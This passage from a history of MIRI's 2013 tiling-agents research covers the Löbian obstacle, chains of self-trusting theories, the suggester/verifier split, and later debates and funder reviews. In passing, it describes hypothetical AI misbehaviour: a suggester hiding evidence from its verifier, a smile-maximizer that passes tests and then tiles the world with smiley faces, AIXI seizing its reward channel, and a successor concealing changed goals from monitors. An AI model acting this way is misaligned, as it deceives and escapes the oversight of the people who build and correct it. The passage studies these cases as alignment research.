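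This removes one way of deriving a contradiction but does not show how a parent could approve a successor. The system in the counterexample can already prove that 3 + 3 is not 8, whereas a parent has to trust its successor's conclusions about actions the parent has never examined.

In her interview with MIRI later in 2013, Fallenstein explained why she still expected the difficulty to return with probabilities. Löb's theorem, she said, is one of many results that use self-reference to prove limits on what a system can do. Others are Tarski's theorem, Russell's paradox and Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments defeat simple forms of probabilistic reasoning, and the failure of exact self-knowledge is an example.

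### What was missing and what later work ruled out

Yudkowsky did not consider the obstacle resolved. He wanted a version that a computer could run and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent using it. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the paper's extension to probabilities as "very crude".

A reader of the draft found that the principle also gives little guidance for decisions. Suppose an agent can take a sure $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence asserts that its own probability is below 10%, so its probability is 10% and the gamble is worth $9 on average. Yet an agent that satisfies the principle can still take the $5. The agent is certain that it will not gamble, and the principle hardly limits what it believes would happen if it did. It may believe that the sentence would then probably be true, which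 would make the gamble worth less than $5. Another reader had met similar problems when combining the principle with UDT.

The system also cannot fully endorse its own principle. The 2013 paper showed that it cannot be certain of the general statement that its beliefs about its probabilities are accurate, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later proved that it cannot give any positive probability to this statement together with its own coherence. The result came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on a system that would come to trust itself by repeatedly assuming the statement and updating on it, which is impossible if the statement has probability zero. The principle therefore holds for each sentence separately, as an outside observer can verify, but a parent that does not know what its successor will do needs the general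 statement.

Fallenstein found a stranger consequence, described in *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*. It again involves the sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Under the weaker principle, p(G) has to be 1. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being below 1, and also to its being above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. By the usual rules of probability, it must also assign probability 1 to all these statements being true together. No ordinary number satisfies them all, so the system assigns probability 1 to its numbers including infinitely small fractions and infinitely large whole numbers. The same post avoids this by dropping the rule that lets the system combine infinitely many statements of probability 1, while keeping a version of the reflection principle.

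Beliefs like these are dangerous for an agent that reasons about what will happen "eventually". *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless chain of agents who want somebody to press a button. Each has to press it unless certain that a later agent will. If an agent were less than certain that it or a later agent would press the button, it would also be less than certain about the later agents alone, so it would have to press the button itself. That would make a press certain, which contradicts the assumption. Every agent is therefore certain that somebody will press the button, and it is consistent for none of them ever to do so.

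The post proves this for reflective oracles, idealized devices derived from Christiano's logic, and reports a similar failure for the logic itself. A commenter pointed out that the problem arises only if the chain can continue forever, because somebody presses the button if the chain has to end.

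## The tiling agents paper of 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posted their paper on tiling agents as a draft in June 2013 and revised it that October. It is about 20,000 words long and assumes the reader is comfortable with mathematics. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) announced it as an account of one of the key open problems in the institute's research. MIRI released it alongside a paper on the prisoner's dilemma work from the April workshop.

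In the paper, a tiling agent approves successors that are "highly similar" to it, not just exact copies. A successor may be faster or better at finding proofs, but it must have the same goal and apply the same kind of test to the agents it builds.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained that the partial solutions were meant to make two harder problems easier to state: how to design tiling agents that reason with probabilities, and how to design ones with limited time to think. The paper uses first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because logicians have good tools for studying what theories in this language can prove about their own proofs. Yudkowsky granted that the language describes most of the real world poorly, but it is better suited to the inside of a computer chip, where he expected an AI's early rewrites to take place.

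Like the agent in the register puzzle, these agents take an action only after proving that it leads either to the goal or to a harmless default.

Let G mean that the outcome is the goal or the default. From the successor's program, the parent can prove b → □(b → G) for every action b. That is, if the successor does b, it has a proof that doing b leads to G. The parent needs to prove b → G, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from deriving this from b → □(b → G).

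### An endless chain of theories

A chain of successors that descends through the hierarchy T₀, T₁, T₂ eventually reaches the bottom, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an endless list of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each consists of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for the next theory on the list. An agent that uses U₀ could approve a successor that uses U₁, which could approve one that uses U₂. No theory on the list has an axiom asserting its own soundness, and since each contains at least Peano arithmetic, no successor would use a theory weaker than that.

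The definition looks circular, since each theory refers to another that is defined in the same way. Gödel's coding allows this, just as it allows a sentence to refer to itself. The trouble is that all the theories are inconsistent. U₀ can reason as follows:

1. Suppose U₀ proves a contradiction.
2. The theories on the list differ only in their numbers. Raising each of these numbers by one turns the proof into a proof of a contradiction in U₁.
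3. Whatever U₁ proves is true, so U₁ does not prove a contradiction.
4. Therefore U₀ does not prove one either.

U₀ proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory on the list.

Will Sawin and Fallenstein found another proof at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, and Stiennon wrote it up in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*. They showed that a definition of this kind has only one solution, meaning that any two lists of theories that provably fit it prove the same theorems. One list that fits consists entirely of inconsistent theories. If U₁ proves everything, then a theory that trusts U₁ must also prove everything, so it is inconsistent too, as the definition requires. Since there is only one solution, every list that fits the definition consists of inconsistent theories.

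### A condition that is true for every number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by attaching a condition to the trust. In the new version, the theory Uₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the following axiom for each statement X:

**If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then: if Uₙ₊₁ proves X, then X.**

Standard set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out almost all of modern mathematics, is far stronger than Peano arithmetic. Mathematicians generally believe that set theory is consistent. If it is, no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in it, so the condition holds for every n.

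Each theory can check its own condition. U₅ can prove that the number 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, and so that whatever U₆ proves is true. An agent that uses U₅ can therefore approve a successor that uses U₆. That successor can check the number 6 in the same way and approve a successor of its own.

The argument that made the first chain inconsistent no longer works. At step 2, U₀ has to prove that raising the numbers by one turns each of its proofs into a proof in U₁. This requires proving that the condition holds at every level, not only for particular numbers. That would amount to proving that set theory is consistent, which U₀ cannot do.

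The new theories might still be inconsistent for some other reason. To rule this out, suppose first that set theory is inconsistent, and that 1,000 is the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The condition then fails for U₁₀₀₀, so its extra axioms add nothing to Peano arithmetic. U₉₉₉ is Peano arithmetic plus trust in Peano arithmetic, which is T₁ in the original hierarchy. U₉₉₈ is T₂, and so on up to U₀, which is T₁₀₀₀. All of these are consistent. So if set theory is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent, and set theory can prove this implication.

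The contrapositive is that if U₀ is inconsistent, then set theory is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, set theory could prove this by a line-by-line check of the contradiction's proof, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, set theory would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, so is U₀. The consistency of the other theories follows one at a time, starting with U₁. U₀ proves that U₁ is consistent, so a contradiction in U₁ would lead to one in U₀.

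The logician Albert Visser had devised a very similar chain. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents it with the same kind of condition on set theory.

### The false belief it requires

An agent that uses U₀ believes that set theory is inconsistent. If we add to U₀ the assumption that the condition holds for every number, the step of raising the numbers by one works again, and the enlarged theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. So U₀ can refute the added assumption, which means it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory.

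The agent can check any number anyone names and will find that it does not encode a contradiction, but the agent remains certain that some other number does. These beliefs could all be true together only if some whole numbers were infinitely large, as in Fallenstein's version of probabilistic reflection.

At the December workshop, Fallenstein and Christiano looked for a chain of theories that prove nothing false. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* kept the condition but weakened what follows from it. The condition now implies only that the next theory is *consistent*, not that everything the next theory proves is true. If set theory is consistent, then so are all the theories in the new chain. Their extra axioms are then true, and therefore so is everything they prove.

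Consistency is enough for some goals. One is "the world is never destroyed", provided that the world runs like a computer program, so that a calculation can settle whether it has been destroyed by any given time. If the successor's action does lead to destruction, a long enough calculation will show this, and the successor's theory can prove the result. If the theory had also proved that the action is safe, it would be inconsistent, so a parent that knows the theory is consistent can trust its proofs of safety. The argument fails for a goal such as "somebody eventually presses the button", because no finite calculation shows that nobody ever will.

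Fallenstein also found that the agents in this chain eventually stop losing strength as measured by the ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Each theory still proves slightly less than the one before, since U₀ proves that U₁ is consistent and U₁ cannot prove this itself.

Logicians already knew that chains like Fallenstein's exist. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a computable list of theories in which each theory proves the next consistent and all the theorems are true. The same result shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any computable list of consistent theories, that *every* theory on it proves the next one consistent. Any chain of this kind therefore has to leave something unproved in general, as Fallenstein's does with a condition that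 holds for each number but has no general proof.

Pakhomov and Walsh later settled how far trust can go without false beliefs. They constructed a chain in which each theory correctly trusts the next about statements that something eventually happens, which would cover the button. They also proved that no computable chain can do the same for all statements of the form "from some time on, this is always so". Each theory in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain trusts the next about every statement, including these. If one of these theories proved only truths, its trust in the next would be correct, and so would every later theory's trust in its successor. The chain starting from that theory would then be of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh proved impossible. Every theory in a computable chain with full trust must therefore prove something false. The condition that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose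 led to the particular mistake about set theory, but another condition would have led to a different mistake.

### Safe for κ steps

The paper also adapts the method that Fallenstein had invented for Quirrell's game, in which an agent trusts its own theory up to an unspecified number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write this number as κ, the Greek letter kappa. Every agent uses the same theory, which consists of Peano arithmetic and the following axiom for each statement X:

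**If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves X, then X holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.**

An agent acts after proving that the action is safe for κ steps. It can approve a successor that follows the same rule because, as in Quirrell's game, the step lost through the axiom has already passed by the time the successor acts.

This theory needs no false beliefs about numbers. If κ stands for 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If all the axioms are true when κ stands for 5, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ stands for 5. This is what the new axioms mean when κ stands for 6, because κ − 1 is then 5, so they are true for 6 too. The same reasoning leads from 6 to 7 and onward, so the axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. As in the game, an outside observer can therefore see that a plan the theory proves safe for κ steps is safe forever.

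The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought the theory would be an odd state of mind for a rational agent and presented it as a technical demonstration. The agent is supposed to care about what happens at every future time, yet it tests its plans against a number it knows nothing about, and it is unclear what κ would mean to it. The agent also has to remain ignorant of κ, because if the shared theory included the axiom that κ is greater than 0, the theory's trust in its own proofs about ordinary arithmetic would become unconditional, and by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent.

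### Four kinds of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed four properties that they wanted from a reasoning agent:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** Agents can go on approving successors forever without their mathematics falling below some fixed level.
- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief.** An agent that knows it would accept every single case of a statement also accepts the general statement.
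- **Reflective trust.** An agent trusts the theory it is using now.
- **Naturalistic trust.** An agent trusts sound reasoning wherever it finds it, including in systems that it did not build.

The paper achieves only the first two. Peano arithmetic lacks the second because it can prove that it has a proof of Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, but cannot infer the theorem itself from this. The theory with κ can make this inference if κ is greater than 0.

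That theory falls short of reflective trust because it always subtracts a step, which an agent that fully trusted its present reasoning would not need to do.

To see what naturalistic trust would involve, suppose an agent finds a computer in its environment that searches for proofs in the agent's own theory. The computer displays a useful theorem, and the agent has checked that the display shows only theorems the computer has proved. The agent would use the theorem if it had found the proof itself. But it knows only that a proof exists, so it has to treat the theorem as unproved until it has gone through the proof line by line.

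Such caution can be reasonable, as a parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates. A mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor's proof relied on a proof by her own advisor, and so on without end. The mathematician insists that infinitely many people have each proved the theorem in a slightly different way, although nobody proved it without relying on someone else. Löb's theorem prevents this in a system like Peano arithmetic. Each advisor would have to use a weaker system than her student, so the chain would end with somebody who had proved the theorem without an advisor's help. A theory of naturalistic trust would need to let an agent use the theorem on the computer screen without letting it accept the mathematician's theorem.

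### The Vingean and naturalistic principles

The paper also sets out principles that any good account of self-modifying agents should respect. One is the Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who pointed out that an author cannot say exactly what a much smarter character would do. Similarly, an agent that builds a smarter successor cannot predict exactly what the successor will do.

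In the paper, a parent may therefore refer to its successor's actions only in general terms, such as "for every action b that the successor might take". It can inspect the successor's design and show that the motors never move without a valid proof, but it may not simulate the successor to check what it does.

The naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself as part of the world. Yudkowsky had objected in 2012 to designs in which an agent judges changes to its own code differently from other actions. The paper shows why such designs are tempting, because they make the Löbian obstacle easy to avoid. The agent could use a rule with two parts:

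- An action in the outside world must provably achieve the goal.
- A change to the agent's own code must provably leave it taking only those actions that it has proved to satisfy this same rule.

Under this rule, the agent only has to establish that its later version will keep applying the rule, which it can do by reading the new code. It does not have to conclude that its later actions will be good.

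Without the boundary between the agent and the world, a similar rule can fail completely. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is good or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. By this definition, any action the agent can prove acceptable is acceptable. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the agent can prove that every action is acceptable, including harmful ones. The two-part rule avoids this only because actions in the outside world must pass a separate test.

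The boundary is hard to maintain in a physical machine. If the agent plugs in a new processor, an object in the outside world becomes part of its mind, and it is unclear which part of the rule applies. The boundary also does not protect the agent. If the rule forbids a change to its code, the agent might build a device that makes the change from outside.

### What the parent cannot see

Up to this point in the paper, the parent and successor know the same facts about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then give the successor sensors, so it can act on information its parent lacks. The parent could prove separately for each possible combination of sensor readings that the successor will act well, but the number of combinations grows too fast for this to be practical. Ten on/off sensors have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

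The parent should instead be able to reason that the successor's sensors are accurate, and that adding true information to a trustworthy theory leaves it trustworthy. To express this, the paper uses set theory to describe what it means for a statement to be true of the environment. The parent can then state that whatever the successor concludes from accurate readings is true.

This brings back the descent to weaker theories. A successor that reasons in set theory needs a parent whose theory is strong enough to prove that set theory has a model, and that parent's own parent needs a stronger theory still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected the method with κ to solve this too, but did not work out a proof.

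### The suggester and the coin

The paper divides a proof-based agent into a suggester, which looks for actions and for proofs that they are good, and a verifier, which checks the proofs and controls whether the agent acts. The suggester can use any method, including guesswork and code that nobody understands. Only the verifier has to be reliable, and it can be small and simple because it just checks proofs line by line. A parent agent can therefore approve a successor after examining only its verifier, even if the successor's suggester is brilliant and unpredictable.

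The division works because logical proof is monotonic, meaning a valid proof stays valid no matter what one learns later. Even a malicious suggester can therefore do little harm. If it withholds a good proof, the agent does nothing, which is acceptable. The conclusion of any proof it does offer follows from the axioms, whatever else the suggester knows.

Probabilities are not monotonic, and the paper shows the consequences with a bet on a coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The verifier approves any action with an average payoff of at least $20. The average for a fair coin is $30 (the draft mistakenly gives $25), so the verifier approves the bet.

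Suppose the suggester has seen the coin land tails and does not tell the verifier. The verifier still calculates $30 and approves, although the bet is now certain to pay $10. The calculation contains no error, so checking it again would not help. A suggester could even propose the bet only when it has seen tails, and the agent would then get $10 every time it bet instead of the calculated average of $30. An untrusted suggester therefore becomes dangerous once the agent acts on expected values.

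The paper offers only a crude way around this. The successor has to observe the value of every uncertain quantity before it acts, so that the suggester cannot hide any of them. The parent can approve a successor that obeys this requirement, but the successor is hardly reasoning with probabilities any more. It cannot even start with a probability and revise it, because it learns by adding axioms while keeping the old ones. If it began by setting the quantity that represents heads to 0.7, then set it to 1 after seeing the coin land heads, it could prove that 0.7 equals 1.

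Christiano's probabilistic logic did not fill the gap, because nobody had yet built an agent that used it to make decisions. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought it was progress to be able to say exactly why the division between suggester and verifier fails for agents that maximize expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (2025) later sketched tiling results for such agents.

### Agents that cannot search forever

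The last problem in the paper arises even in a world without uncertainty. An agent that accepts any action leading to the goal needs a different rule if some outcomes are better than others. The obvious rule, taking the best available action, requires comparing every possibility, which no agent has time to do outside very simple worlds. For example, a delivery driver with thirty stops has more possible routes than any computer could list.

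One reader thought that this ruled out maximization too quickly. A poker player tries to maximize average winnings without seeing the other players' cards, and an agent could similarly maximize its expected results without knowing the outcomes of calculations it has not made. But the agent would then need to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, and logical uncertainty was still an unsolved problem.

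An agent could instead accept any action that is good enough, as the verifier does with its $20 threshold. The paper shows how weak this criterion is. Suppose an agent must reach an expected utility of 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵) and finds an action worth 10 quadrillion. It could simply take that action, but the criterion also permits a lottery with a 30% chance of taking it, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of *destroying* 10 quadrillion. The lottery's expected utility is 3 quadrillion minus 1 quadrillion, which is exactly the required 2 quadrillion.

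A third approach is to start with a default plan and replace it whenever the agent can prove that another plan is better. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, but Yudkowsky called its criterion for swapping "underspecified". The approach depends heavily on what the agent compares a new plan with. Ideally, it would compare the plan with continuing to search. But to evaluate further search, it would have to know how well the actions it later proves good will turn out, which raises the Löbian obstacle again.

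Comparing the new plan with the current one is much easier. In the paper's example, an agent must save the Earth's 7 billion people from an asteroid that is about to hit. Its default plan is to do nothing, in which case everyone dies. The first alternative it finds is to save 1,000 people immediately and then shut down. This is provably better than the default, so the agent adopts it and shuts down without looking for a way to save everyone else.

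## The argument over whether proof-based toy models were worth studying

Nobody at MIRI expected to build the agents described in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), so the paper had to explain why agents that act only on proof were worth years of study. Critics questioned the value of this work as soon as the paper appeared, and some of them later advised one of MIRI's largest funders.

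### The case for starting with toy models

MIRI's argument began with the fact that small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, those goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, but almost no chance of surviving a billion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argued that testing whether a change works well on average is not enough for changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals, where one mistake could be catastrophic. Proofs avoid the accumulation of risk because every rewrite relies on the same axioms.

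Yudkowsky had a separate argument for studying agents with unlimited time to look for proofs, based on his comparison with perfect chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could follow the possible lines of play only part of the way and had to estimate the rest. But Yudkowsky argued that someone who cannot even describe a program that follows them all to the end does not understand what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of building one that runs on a real machine. He thought that anyone who could not solve the paper's simple problems must likewise be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI, though he admitted that he could not be certain the analogy held.

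He valued the Löb problem because it is precise. A researcher can check whether a proof works, which is harder with a purely verbal argument. He did not claim that Löb's theorem would prevent anyone from building AI. Anyone who managed to build a Friendly AI, he wrote, was "not troubled by the Lob problem" and might have solved it as a side effect of something else.

In Fallenstein's 2013 interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser raised Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as possible precedents, since mathematicians had proved both a decade or two after somebody found a promising line of attack. Those conjectures had exact statements, however, unlike "goal stability under self-modification". Fallenstein agreed that the work was risky and might be heading in the wrong direction, but argued that if researchers waited until they knew how advanced AI would work, they might have too little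 time left before an intelligence explosion. She did not expect anyone to put the current results directly into an AI, but hoped they would lead to insights that would lead to further insights.

### One model among ten billion

Commenting on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, someone named Jonah asked why this particular model should matter, since one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that learns from its wins which positions to value. Jonah argued that if there were 10 billion such models, all about equally likely to resemble a real AI, work on any one would almost certainly be useless. Jonah thought MIRI would reduce AI risk more by teaching people to reason well and building a community of people who cared about the world's welfare, and that researchers could work on safety once they had a clearer idea of what advanced AI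 would look like.

Yudkowsky answered that a wrong attempt in research can still be useful, unlike a wrong guess at a password. Ideas from one computer program, for example, are useful in the next, even though each program is different. He would also have welcomed a paper on economies if it showed how one economy could build another while keeping all prices tied to the same basic values. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but it let critics state exactly what they disliked about it, such as its tendency to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards. He hoped somebody would find five important properties that the tiling agents lack.

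Jonah replied that progress usually depends on experiments. An engineer who finds that a material is too weak for bridges can discard every design that uses it, but MIRI had no similar way to rule out designs. He guessed that the first advanced AI would resemble the human mind, with many specialized parts and no mathematically defined goal. Yudkowsky remarked that some early flying machines had feathers and beaks and did not work very well. By then he did not know how to continue, and he recommended a standard AI textbook.

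Jonah's number depends on the assumption that researchers who study one model learn nothing about the others, and Yudkowsky was right to reject that assumption. But his answer would justify studying almost any clear model. It gives no particular reason to think that a difficulty with formal proof would also affect AI systems that do not use proof.

### Bounding the risk without proofs

Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, found most of MIRI's picture of advanced AI reasonable, but he doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, or that it could. He also expected that building any AI would require solving most of MIRI's problems, so people would solve them in the course of more fundamental work. Still, he thought it sensible for researchers with different intuitions to pursue different programs.

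To limit the total risk over a long series of rewrites, he would have started with a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Fallenstein worked out how the idea might apply to an AI. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures the AI's quality, and a score of 0 means a permanent catastrophe. The AI may make a rewrite only if its expected score afterward is at least as high as its present one.

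If the score starts at 0.99, its average after a billion rewrites is still at least 0.99. No score can exceed 1, so the chance that it has fallen to 0 is at most 1%. (A 2% chance would limit the average to at most 0.98.) The AI could even accept a rewrite with a 1% chance of catastrophe if the score rose to 1 in every other case. It could then never take another risk, because the score could not rise any further to offset it.

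Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would guarantee each step. Tests can provide a guarantee if future cases resemble the tested ones, but a rewrite may put the AI in circumstances that no test covered. Steinhardt conceded that martingales might only rephrase the problem, but thought the new phrasing suggested solutions. For example, an AI might take a risk only when it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

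Fallenstein returned to the proposal in her interview with MIRI. She called it a more flexible version of her own requirement, but said that the AI would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. A total risk of 1% spread over a billion rewrites averages one in 100 billion for each, the figure she had already given. A martingale lets the AI distribute this risk unevenly but doesn't change the total.

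### Whether the obstacle comes from a naive strategy

Steinhardt's more basic objection was that Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to a naive way of proving things. People predict their own behavior without this problem. Engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although no single method works for every program.

Steinhardt sketched how an AI might do the same when it replaces the code that chooses its actions. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, then list every move between groups that the new code might cause, erring on the side of listing too many. A computer can easily check a finite system like this. Since the AI writes the new code itself, it can choose code it is able to check. He thought MIRI had seen one naive strategy fail and was trying to build a whole branch of logic to rescue it, when it should have looked for a better strategy,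 starting with the existing research on similar problems.

Fallenstein replied that these methods work when an AI can examine its successor in detail, but that this soon becomes impossible. Suppose the first AI builds a second, and so on up to the millionth. The 999,999th designs the millionth using principles that the first cannot understand, so the first has to rely on a general argument that every AI in the chain is safe because its predecessor would build only a safe one. This argument requires the first AI to trust proofs it has not seen. The Löbian obstacle arises from that requirement, not from the lack of a method that can analyze every program.

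Fallenstein and Steinhardt used a thought experiment to clarify their disagreement. A computer runs a copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes without losing his values. Fallenstein expected the copy to fail unless it used formally verified proofs. She guessed that Steinhardt believed there was a kind of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, that was safe enough for the task and not subject to Löb's theorem. He said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought such reasoning might exist but doubted that AI researchers would come across it by accident.

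In another commenter's example, which partly supports both sides, a robot bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot plans to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the module can approve the change by checking that the two routines give the same results. Steinhardt's approach suits changes like this. But if the robot plans to install a cleverer safety module, one that can approve plans too complicated for the old module to follow, the old module has to trust the new one's judgment, as Fallenstein's first AI has to trust the later ones.

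### The meeting of October 2013

In October 2013, Steinhardt discussed his doubts with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he often criticized MIRI's strategy in conversations with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part.

According to the transcript Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to advanced AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialized programs. He and Yudkowsky believed that a safe AI would need a different design from the start, much as autopilot software does. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to a project about to finish an AI designed without them. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale and thought developers could add safety later if researchers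 had done more technical work on it beforehand.

Amodei asked whether the demand for rigor applied to every component of a Friendly AI. If Google built a neural network that could see as well as a person, would it be unsafe to use because nobody understood its inner workings? Yudkowsky was happy to include it, provided that it only supplied information and made no decisions. He wanted rigor in the parts that control how the system rewrites itself, where an error could permanently change its purpose.

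The group agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. In Amodei's summary, Steinhardt took this as a reason to rely more on statistics, and Yudkowsky as a reason to try harder for formal guarantees. Yudkowsky added that he wanted an AI to prove theorems about its own reasoning, not about the outside world. For instance, it might prove that each rewrite of itself could be expected to improve how it handles probabilities, without adding a new chance of error every time.

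Yudkowsky was willing to trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if all of them came from the same source, but he argued that a superintelligent AI would be in a situation unlike any of its trials. He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, and which at first can do so only by making people happy. It would pass 10,000 tests, then cover the world with smiley faces once it became powerful enough. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world was too brittle to be realistic. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well. Its goal would be the same throughout, and the programmers would have misunderstood that goal.

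Yudkowsky worried less about mistaken beliefs than about mistaken values. An AI with a mistaken belief makes bad predictions and can notice the error, but no observation would show it that its values are wrong. He expected defining an AI's values to be about 10% of the work, and building the rest of the system so that those values survived self-improvement to be the other 90%.

His example shows why tests can mislead, but it gives little support to this division of the work, because the AI's goal of producing smiles never changes. A proof that every rewrite preserved that goal would have been correct, and the AI would still have covered the world in smiley faces.

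### Leaving the problem to the AI

Christiano, who had devised the probabilistic logic of 2012, came to doubt that self-improvement needed much separate research. His *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* starts with an AI that shares its designers' values and can estimate any quantity as well as they can. One such quantity is the good or harm a proposed successor would do. The AI will not predictably overrate or underrate it, so it will weigh the successor correctly when deciding what to do. Christiano concluded that people would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI and could safely leave whatever remained to the AI itself.

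He also thought that talk of "billions" of rewrites was misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make an AI more than 13 times as efficient at designing AI, which makes the earlier design work obsolete. Developers could combine small changes into batches with little drawback, so the number of rewrites that matter might be in the tens. With ten rewrites, a 99% chance that all of them succeed allows each about a one in a thousand risk of failure. Testing might show that the risk was that low, if the tests resembled the conditions the AI would later face.

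Christiano did not think most bugs would be dangerous. A dangerous bug has to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goals, and the new program then has to hide the change. Earlier versions of the system could monitor their successors for signs of this.

Christiano considered two reasons why the problem might need work in advance. First, designers might leave some valid kind of argument out of an AI's standards of reasoning. The AI would then treat such arguments as errors and build successors that did the same. Christiano was skeptical, because an AI that aims to predict accurately will tend to adopt whatever reasoning helps it do so. Second, careful developers might fall behind while their AI worked out how to improve itself safely. Early research could save them time, though he guessed that it would not save much.

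He did see reflection as a possible test case for theories of logical uncertainty. He thought an agent should treat its own conclusions as evidence that new information can override, much as it would treat a wise colleague's opinions. Such an agent does not need the unconditional trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

In his argument, Christiano assumes an AI with the right values and human-level judgment. Such an AI could still make a fatal mistake about a successor, but so could people who worked on the problem earlier. The main advantage of starting early is therefore the additional time.

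### The Open Philanthropy review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization run by Karnofsky, reviewed MIRI's research before deciding how much to give it. MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-trust. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped write, because he was one of its four technical advisers. The others were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah.

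Two of the advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who had attended the April 2013 workshop and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a version of parametric polymorphism into proof-checking software, wrote the self-trust paper. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) begins with the three reviews of this paper. The outside reviewer considered it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein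 and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a self-updating program.

The two advisers who reviewed the paper respected the work but doubted that AI safety needed it. One called it a meaningful step forward, but thought that an AI that reasons with probabilities could judge its reliability from experience, as people do. The other found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. This adviser added that even an AI built on proofs could avoid the problem more easily if its designers gave it enough extra axioms for any finite number of successors, or let it improve separate parts of itself within fixed limits. The first adviser rated the work "fairly typical" compared with other AI safety research, and the second rated it "less promising than usual".

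With the exception of the self-trust paper, Open Philanthropy found the research "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output of all the papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

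Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, and recommended a grant of $500,000 instead. It recommended a grant partly because it was uncertain about its verdict on the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Another reason was MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right values. Despite the criticism, this was the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI 2016).

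In his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), MIRI's executive director Nate Soares agreed with much of what the advisers had written. He did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, and he also expected that good reasoning with probabilities would avoid the Löbian obstacle, but MIRI wanted to find out what such reasoning looks like. He argued that a real AI will use rules of thumb, which probably will not work well if they approximate a method that does not work.

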